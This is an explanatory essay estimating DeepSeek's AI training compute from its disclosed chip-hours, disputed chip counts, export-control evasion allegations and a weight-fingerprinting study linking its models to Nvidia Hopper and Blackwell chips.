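The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that this cost excludes earlier research and experiments. These figures are therefore almost no guide to how many chips the company has. A company with 50,000 H800s could supply the same chip-hours in under two and a half days.

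Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H800 and the H20. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* makes the same distinction. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s among the 50,000, and the company shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the total would be:

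10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e

Two people could therefore agree that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips and disagree by a factor of two about its compute.

The official who made the June 2025 claim about how many chips DeepSeek had also told Reuters that the company had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was trying to rent chips there. The official would not say whether the evasion had succeeded (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100" (Fudzilla). Which chip DeepSeek used matters for whether anyone broke the law, but it doesn't change the total in H100e, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

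Later allegations concerned newer chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a report that dealers took servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" in that report. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs that it had used them and declined to say how the government got this information, according to Arab News.

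Outsiders could do little to check that claim until DeepSeek released the model's weights. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random values. Their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of it remain in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce those traces. It matched both versions of DeepSeek's V4 to Blackwell chips and V3 to the Hopper generation. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

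This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, and it doesn't rely on secret sources. But the fingerprint identifies only the chip that started the model, which need not be the one that trained it. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro is based on the size of the model and its training data, and the full range is 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, so the estimate may be better than that range implies. The fingerprint also can't distinguish Blackwells rented in Malaysia, which would probably have been legal at the time, from Blackwells smuggled into Inner Mongolia, which would not. No public evidence settles which DeepSeek used.

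Even without export controls, DeepSeek would have withheld some details of its compute, because it is a private company and a low training cost is good publicity. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories understate their compute both for publicity and because disclosure invites scrutiny under the controls.

The controls do seem to have deprived Washington of one good source of information, the seller. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports on a letter in which Congressman Moolenaar cited records of Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, so they knew a good deal about how it used them, and Moolenaar could later read about it. DeepSeek did not give Nvidia or AMD the usual early access to its next major model, according to a Reuters story in Virginia Business. If DeepSeek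 had been able to buy its Blackwells from Nvidia, Nvidia's order book would show how many it bought, and Washington could subpoena it.
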